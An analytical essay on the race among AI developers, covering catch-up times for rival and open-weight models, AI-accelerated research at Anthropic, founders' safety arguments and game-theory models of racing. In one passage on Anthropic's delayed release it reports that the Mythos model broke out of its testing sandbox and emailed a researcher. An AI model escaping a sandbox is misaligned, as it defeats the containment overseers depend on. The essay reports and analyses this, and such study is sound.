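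Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review of first-mover research, which Golder and Tellis draw on, helps explain the results. It lists technological leadership and early control of scarce assets among a pioneer's possible advantages. It also gives four reasons a latecomer may win: it can acquire the same technology more cheaply, the technology may change, customers' needs may change, and the established company may be slow to invest again. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) adds cases in which the latecomer had a better idea. Maxwell House's Maxim was the first freeze-dried coffee, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice found a better position in the market and overtook it.

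AI has at least two of the conditions that hurt pioneers. Distillation and open-weight models make copying cheap, and the technology changes quickly. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods, against 28% in non-durable goods, and thought the likely reason was that technology changes faster in durable goods. But these markets cannot settle the claim about AI that builds AI, because their products, such as the MITS personal computer, did not halve the time it took to design their successors.

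### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI had a very strong start. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. According to Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, Google's Gemini matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most benchmarks by February 2024. Kosner works for the investment firm Sequoia Capital and was profiling two founders who had helped build Gemini, so the comparison may be generous to Gemini, but Google had clearly caught up within about fifteen months.

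Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded, has gone further. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and expects Anthropic to take the larger share. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also set a new high among public models in June 2026 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Fable 5.1 set another in September, and Fable 5.2 led at the start of December.

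That lead is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's main index in late November only at its highest and most expensive setting. One setting lower, it tied with its closest competitors.

A lead over companies that give their models away has usually lasted a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public proprietary model had first reached each major open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models trailed by roughly two to six months at launch. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Epoch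 Capabilities Index, found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5.

Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the gap customers would notice on unfamiliar work. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

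Even a ten-month lead is short for an agent company deciding whether to train its own model this year. If its model is about as good as the best on sale today, a free model of similar quality will probably exist before the end of next year. The company has to earn back its training costs before then or find some other use for the model, such as improving the next one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

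The strongest reason to think that leads will last longer in future comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Anthropic sees this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share, and eventually all, of the work of building their successors. It wrote that full automation had not arrived and was not inevitable.

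The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that its best model quadrupled their output. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the eightfold rise fits two very different situations. Agents may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little because researchers are waiting on other work, or they may have sped up coding much less, with the extra code worth a lot.

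Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

METR then examined the effect on Anthropic's overall pace. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty,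 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is its own version of the Epoch index, on which its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gave little weight to polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times faster, because the answers took little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

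Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times as it learned more.

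Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious. In a public report in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but a private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

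Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If McCandlish is right, rivals could get some of the same speed-up by learning how Anthropic did it. Part of the lead then depends on secrecy, which may not last in an industry whose researchers often change employers.

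### What faster progress does to a lead

METR measured Anthropic's pace, not its lead over its rivals. Suppose two developers follow the same curve six months apart, and capability, however measured, doubles every *d* months. The leader's capability is then 2^(6/*d*) times the follower's. That is 1.41 times if capability doubles every 12 months, and 2.83 times if it doubles every four. The faster case is plausible, because Anthropic believes that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven.

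The follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. Faster progress has widened the difference between their products on any given day, but the follower doesn't take any longer to catch up.

This explains some of the hurry. If one of two evenly matched developers pauses for a month, the other gets 6% ahead at the slower pace and 19% ahead at the faster one. Customers who compare products on the day they buy will notice the gap, so a developer now loses more sales for each month it spends testing.

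The lead in months grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Suppose the leader builds a model that doubles its pace of research when the follower is six months behind. The table shows the lead at a level of capability that would have taken the leader another two years to reach at the old pace.

| What happens to the follower | Leader's lead at the later level |
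|---|---|
| It rents the leader's model and doubles its own pace immediately | 3 months |
| It doubles its pace when it builds an equally good model | 6 months |
| It builds an equally good model but becomes only 1.5 times as fast | 10 months |
| It never speeds up | 18 months |

AI that helps to build AI therefore lengthens a lead only if the leader benefits more than the follower. The leader might have more chips for running agents and experiments, or better methods that it keeps secret. It might also keep its best models to itself, so rivals couldn't rent them. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

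Shortages already seem to be holding some followers back. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter American controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation, or training on American models' outputs. If so, these restrictions would widen the American lead whether or not American models were improving themselves.

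Other forces shorten a lead. The leader has to find out which ideas work, while the follower can skip many of the failures. If progress also gets harder as models improve, the leader slows down first. The close scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models in November do not suggest that either company is pulling away, although the gap between their unreleased models could be wider.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. At that speed, a six-month lead might be enough, even if it never grew, for the leader to do something rivals could not undo, such as buying up the available chips. The contest would then start to look like the race for a single prize that economists model. An agent company that rents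 its model, or whose model trails the frontier by a few months, has little chance of winning such a race however much it hurries.

### Being first and looking first

Some of the hurry comes from investors. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on them to justify those valuations by continuing to offer better models. The companies also have to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. As of early November, Anthropic planned to go public that month in what could be the largest share offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

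A developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. Releasing the model brings in revenue, but it also gives rivals something to measure themselves against and, if the developer's safeguards fail, to distill. A company that wanted only to protect its research lead would often do well to release late. But investors judge a company largely by what it has launched, so a company that is about to sell shares has good reason to release early.

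The two motives are hard to separate completely, because if investors give the most money to whichever company seems to be ahead, that company can buy more chips and may actually pull ahead. For a start-up that must raise money again within a year or two, an impressive launch may decide whether it survives.

But some companies have raised large sums without launching anything. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month to build a safe superintelligent system before selling any product. It had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025, according to Axios, and has raised more since. Few founders have Sutskever's reputation, so most could not expect the same patience from investors. Because Safe Superintelligence has nothing on sale to compare with other companies' models, outsiders cannot tell whether skipping early products has helped its research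 or caused it to fall behind.

Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in March 2024, at first trained its agents on top of other developers' open-weight models. By 2025 the best of these were Chinese, and Reflection expected to sell to governments and regulated businesses that would not accept a Chinese model. In October 2025, as Kosner recounts, it raised $2 billion to fill this gap in the market by training its own models from scratch, and argued that the United States needed open models to match China's. Fourteen months later, the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days before.

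## The founders' argument that someone more careful should build it

Some founders argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, that they can't trust the company now in the lead, and that a more careful company ought to get there first. This reason for hurrying has little to do with customers or investors. They consider speed part of acting responsibly, because a careful company can't protect anyone if it arrives late. OpenAI began with this argument, and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence began with variations of it.

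### What the founders wrote

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would "be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, which both men saw as the lab to beat. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws largely on Musk's later lawsuit. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology on the world's behalf. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

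OpenAI's public founding announcement that December (OpenAI, 2015) was milder, and neither named Google nor claimed that OpenAI had to be first. It said that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that wording and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced it, but the copy now on OpenAI's website, under the original date, no longer includes the word "safely".

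The founders were in more of a hurry in private. In February 2016, when OpenAI was about ten weeks old, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success rose every year and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. A few days later he wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

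Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. They told reporters that they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, so there has to be an organisation that can train such models and also puts safety first. This argument doesn't depend on beating competitors.

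Ilya Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's 2015 announcement, launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI employee, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Y Combinator (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). In its launch statement, the company promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Its business model was supposed to protect it from short-term commercial pressure. The statement includes no test for whether safety is ahead and no plan for what to do if it falls behind.

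Other founders have given reasons for building AI that don't depend on being more careful than anyone else. Misha Laskin of the open-model developer Reflection AI wants customers to own their AI. Kosner reports that Laskin compares the supplier of a closed model to a landlord, who can raise the rent or limit what the tenant does. A customer that owns its model can also freeze a version and attack it as hard as it likes in testing, without asking permission. Laskin also warns that a state could train deceptive behaviour into an open model, and that a country adopting a Chinese model may also be adopting Chinese chips and software. He wants several competing suppliers, whereas Altman's email treated one particular competitor as the problem.

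Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, founded AMI Labs because he thinks the leading labs are neglecting a better method. According to TechCentral.ie, AMI Labs believes current models generate content well but struggle with practical work that requires reliable behaviour and an understanding of cause and effect. If LeCun is right, a lab that perfects today's models won't reach his goal first, so he has less reason to match its pace.

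### Five premises

The careful-builder argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whether or not this company exists.
2. How well that turns out depends on who builds it.
3. This company would be more careful than the others.
4. A company can influence the outcome only from near the front.
5. The company's entry won't speed up its rivals, or make them less careful, by enough to cancel the gain.

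The claim that AI is coming anyway was at its weakest when Altman first made it. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the key ideas were missing. DeepMind had few serious competitors then. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that founding OpenAI greatly intensified a race that had barely begun. The claim is much stronger in 2026, partly because earlier founders acted on it. Several American and Chinese companies now train models near the frontier and would carry on if any one of them stopped.

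The founders' argument also concerns one company staying out, which is different from the leading companies agreeing to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks such agreements between American labs have become more realistic, and that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also argues for a slower pace but calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A founder who accepts Amodei's view still has to ask whether one more competitor would make an agreement harder to reach.

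How much a builder's care matters depends on how hard it is to control advanced AI. Anthropic's 2023 essay describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to control advanced AI, so even a fairly careless company would probably keep control of it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system far more capable than people, and a careful company can at most prove the danger and warn others. Care makes the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where control is possible but takes a lot of work.

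In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic looks very good if AI's problems are difficult but competent, conscientious people can solve them with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever is ahead. Amodei replies that the risk depends on which safeguards a developer builds, how well it can inspect a model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. That is a good answer for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, where filters and restricted access plainly matter. It is a weaker answer in the pessimistic scenario, and Anthropic itself has said it should act as if it might be in that scenario.

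### Are they really more careful?

Every founder in this story has compared their own intentions with a rival's conduct. That comparison favors the newcomer, which has not yet had to choose between a safeguard and a large sum of money. OpenAI started as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish. It later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped sharing its technology openly. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, these changes helped drive Anthropic's founders out.

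Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each would require. It committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

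Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, give a fairly sympathetic account of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, which by its second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced, and Williams and Freund think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he accepts that readers could easily have taken the earlier version as binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions.

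Even on the sympathetic reading, the revision damages the founders' argument. They presented their company as a protection against careless rivals, but the revised commitment lapses when rivals are careless, which is when that protection is most needed.

But Anthropic has also put safety and other concerns ahead of revenue. In October 2026 the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of the company's actions that seemed to contradict its mission, including heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, which Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic's biology filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. The company won't sell to firms under Chinese control, even when they operate through third countries. It had models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but put none on general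 sale until June, when it had better protection against their use in hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive, but believes that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

Anthropic's decision to delay Mythos persuaded at least one doubter. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, had always liked Anthropic but found its rationale for building powerful AI a little odd, and "convenient, even". He had also been unimpressed when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, since OpenAI gave up nothing and the model turned out to be harmless. Mythos, by contrast, broke out of its sandbox during testing and reached the open internet, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him. Anthropic held the model back although it had a fast-growing business in coding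 agents, and gave early access to companies that could use it to repair their defences. Bau concluded that the strategy was working, "at least so far", though he expected investors and the national-security establishment to press for an early end to the pause.

Although Coxon resigned, his evidence is mixed. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, in a post that drew more than 125 million views. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that mounting pressure would make the company cut corners in its oversight. He had been there only four months, so he may not have seen much. He also left two months before he would have received any shares, which makes it hard to attribute his warning to money.

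In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus goes further and argues that Amodei isn't that different from Altman. He complains that both men make extravagant predictions and quietly move the dates, and he criticises Anthropic for letting the US military use Claude to help select targets. But he also credits Amodei with resisting the use of AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and to choose military targets without human involvement. Anthropic's overall record supports a modest version of the founders' claim, that the company has sometimes been more careful than its business required, while its position still allowed it.

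### How near the front is near enough?

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for studying the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also have to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence to convince other people of this can probably come only from large models.

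These are reasons to have a frontier model, but not necessarily to sell one or be ahead of everyone else. Anthropic, for example, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the models already on sale had narrowed. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, but they have since made some of this research possible for people who don't train models themselves.

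The reply is partly that each generation of models costs more than the last, and a company that sells nothing needs investors as patient as Sutskever's. Access matters too, since the most worrying behaviour may show up first in models that developers haven't released. These are reasons to stay close to the front, but they don't show that a company has to lead, and Anthropic has given conflicting signals about this. Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better, and he wrote in his November essay that a company can still influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully.

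### The race to the top

Amodei calls this influence the "race to the top". In his November essay he writes that it means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to make other companies adopt them. Bau understood the phrase to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab could set the norms. Amodei rejects that reading, writing that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

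Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Published safety research also helps, because rivals can use it without repeating the work. Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but sees a possible flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

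Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company at the front can do more to raise the others' standards, but it also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practice, and so draws its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the practices at "the top" were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks they are woefully inadequate. He also points out that Anthropic could set the same example from second or joint first place.

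Some evidence suggests that rivals do copy. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now require leading developers to publish something similar. OpenAI and DeepMind might have written their frameworks anyway, since they faced many of the same questions from governments and their own staff. But Anthropic published first, and many later documents used its policy as a model, so it seems to deserve part of the credit.

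But rivals have mostly copied the measures that take little effort. A framework is easy to write, and each company decides how much to promise in it. When a safeguard drives customers away, rivals have a reason to do the opposite, and Amodei says that some advertise their models as more permissive on biology. As far as he knows, no other frontier company has followed Anthropic in refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Amodei is defending his company's record, but these examples are easier to believe because they don't support his theory.

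Companies can also copy each other's decisions to weaken safety policies. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's weaker policy as an excuse to weaken theirs, without adding the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. But the revised policy also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and can introduce something equivalent at a similar cost.

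### What a new competitor does to the others

OpenAI's arrival changed its rivals' behaviour before the company had built anything. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the next day, according to a later email from co-founder Greg Brockman. By February Musk was telling Brockman to offer more, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them.

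Google's response to ChatGPT mattered more than higher salaries, which do no harm in themselves. OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had created as a safer alternative to Google, had made Google hurry. Kosner recounts that Google's chief executive declared a "code red" at the beginning of 2023 and brought back the company's founders to help it catch up. A few months later Google merged its two main AI labs, and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had spent years on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, moved to the new Gemini model.

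It is hard to judge how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and somebody would probably have released a similar product before long. Anthropic's experience supports this. Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release Claude, and within months OpenAI had set off the rush anyway. On the other hand, several of Anthropic's founders had helped make the rush possible before that decision, by leading the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT.

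OpenAI's founders heard this objection early. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building advanced AI. Similarly, Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. This secrecy limits how much rivals can learn from a newcomer, but it can't hide a successful product like the one that alarmed Google.

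A new competitor may change how much its rivals spend on safety as well as how fast they move. A founder deciding whether to enter has to weigh both effects against any good the company would do.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that if one of the existing labs is first to build very advanced AI, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. A more careful company is thinking of entering. If it arrived first, the chance would be 10%, and it has one chance in four of doing so. Ignoring any effect on its rivals, the total risk after it enters is

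0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%.

The newcomer's entry has lowered the risk by 2.5 percentage points, so it does good overall only if the extra speed and carelessness it causes add less than that. This margin is small, because the total would return to 20% if competition from the newcomer raised every company's risk, including its own, by one seventh.

More generally, if *r* is the risk when an existing lab arrives first, *e* the risk when the entrant does, and *p* the entrant's chance of being first, entry helps only if the risk it adds is less than *p*(*r* − *e*). The founders estimate *e* themselves, and they have a strong incentive to estimate it too low. The next table holds *r* at 20% and *p* at one in four, and varies only the true value of *e*.

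| Real risk if the entrant arrives first | Total risk before any effect on rivals | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as the founders believe | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 12% | 18% | 2 points |
| 15% | 18.75% | 1.25 points |
| 18% | 19.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 25% | 21.25% | Entry already does harm |

If founders' safety advantage over their rivals is half what they think, they have half as much room for added risk. This mistake is likely because people who rate their own safety highly are more likely to start AI companies. Of two equally careful people, one who estimates her own risk at 18% will probably stay out, while one who estimates it at 10% will go ahead. A disproportionate number of AI companies will therefore have founders who overrated themselves.

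Founders can also overrate their chance of winning. If an entrant has a one-in-ten chance of winning and is as careful as it believes, it can add only 1 percentage point of risk before it does more harm than good. If its real risk is 15%, the limit is half a point. A company that starts now, with several well-funded developers ahead of it, has a weaker case on these grounds than OpenAI had in 2015.

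The race to the top also lowers the risk from the existing labs. If they copy enough of the entrant's practices to bring their own risk down from 20% to 18%, the total becomes 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 18% = 16%, and the entrant can add up to 4 points of risk before the total is back at 20%. Cutting the rivals' risk by a point lowers the total three times as much as cutting the entrant's own, because the rivals are three times as likely to arrive first. An entrant that was no more careful than anyone else, or that had no chance of winning, could therefore still do some good this way. But if the entrant weakens its practices and rivals copy that too, their risk rises. At 21% instead of 20%, the entrant can add only 1.75 points instead of 2.5.

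These figures also bear on whether to lead or to follow closely. Suppose a company in second place has a 10% chance of arriving first and lowers its rivals' risk by 1 point. Taking the lead would raise its chance to 50% and the reduction to 2 points. If the company's own risk is 10%, leading cuts the total risk from 18.1% to 14%, which would justify a good deal of acceleration. If its own risk is really 20%, leading cuts the total only from 19.1% to 19%, because the company lowers its rivals' risk by twice as much but those rivals are much less likely to arrive first. The case for leading therefore depends almost entirely on the company being as careful as it thinks it is, unlike the case for setting an example from second place.

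The calculation assumes that only the first arrival matters. Amodei hopes that carefully built AI will help defend against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If those defences were imperfect, slower rivals could still cause a catastrophe after the careful company won. If the rivals added 5 points of danger, the risk after a careful win would be 15% instead of 10%, and the entrant would again have only 1.25 points to spare.

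Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Coxon objects partly because he thinks a private company shouldn't be guessing them. He called entering the last stage of the race a "hubristic gamble", and thought that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem at top speed would need extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. The founders would answer that staying out is also a gamble, and a worse one by their estimates. But only the founders and their investors have a say in whether to take a risk that falls on everyone.

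## Why rivals spend less on safety than they would like

A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to explain why competition makes the trade-off between speed and safety harder. Two rivals might both skip the extra month even if each would prefer that both took it. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm would be spread thinly, appear late or be hard to trace.

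Economists study such situations as games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. In the models below, companies that dislike risk can end up taking a lot of it. This result depends on a few assumptions, some of which are doubtful for AI. Experiments with people only partly support the models.

### A worked example

This model is an illustration, and its percentages are not estimates of real danger. Each of *n* equal labs has one unit of resources and puts a share *x* into speed and 1 − *x* into safety. A lab's chance of finishing first is its share of the total put into speed, so a lab that puts in 0.4 against a single rival's 0.2 wins two times in three. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − *x* and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if it loses or there is a catastrophe.

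If the other labs' speeds add up to *Y*, a lab can expect to earn

*x*(1 − *x*) / (*x* + *Y*).

More speed makes a win likelier but less safe. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two effects balance:

(1 − 2*x*)(*x* + *Y*) = *x*(1 − *x*).

In a Nash equilibrium, no lab can do better by changing its own split while the others keep theirs. Equal labs all choose the same *x*, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this and dividing by *x* leaves *n*(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − *x*, and therefore

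*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

Since *x* is also the chance that the winner causes a catastrophe, the risk is 33% with two labs, 40% with three and 44% with five. It approaches 50% as more labs join.

Racing leaves the labs themselves worse off. With two labs, each wins half the time and two thirds of wins are safe, so each has a 0.33 chance of winning safely. If both cut their spending on speed to 10%, each would still win half the time, and its chance of a safe win would rise to 0.45. But either lab could then raise its own share to 23% and win 70% of the time, which would lift its chance of a safe win to 0.54 and cut the other's to 0.27. The other lab's best reply is 30%, and the first lab's best reply to that is 33%. Both soon return to about 33%, where each still wins half the time.

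The model also applies to founders who want to enter the race because they would be more careful. In the break-even calculation, such an entrant had a one in four chance of finishing first, and a rise of one seventh in every lab's risk was enough to cancel the good it did. In this model, adding a fourth equal lab raises the risk from 40% to 43%, or by one fourteenth, which is half the break-even rise. Adding a third lab raises the risk by a fifth, which is more than the break-even rise.

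### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of this kind predates OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

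The number *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins however careful it is, so a team gains little by cutting safety. If *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Their model also includes a measure of how much each team minds losing, called enmity, or *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and gives enmity an ordinary commercial meaning. Enmity between firms is low if arriving first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy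 that the losers also depend on.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each such win is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

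*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely.

Armstrong and his co-authors then let the teams learn more, and the risk went up. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
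|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its rivals can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and usually it wouldn't. But if the team knows a rival is just behind, it can be sure the cut would change the result. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so its safety level *s* equals its lead divided by *e*. If it took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Two teams that know they are tied take no precautions.

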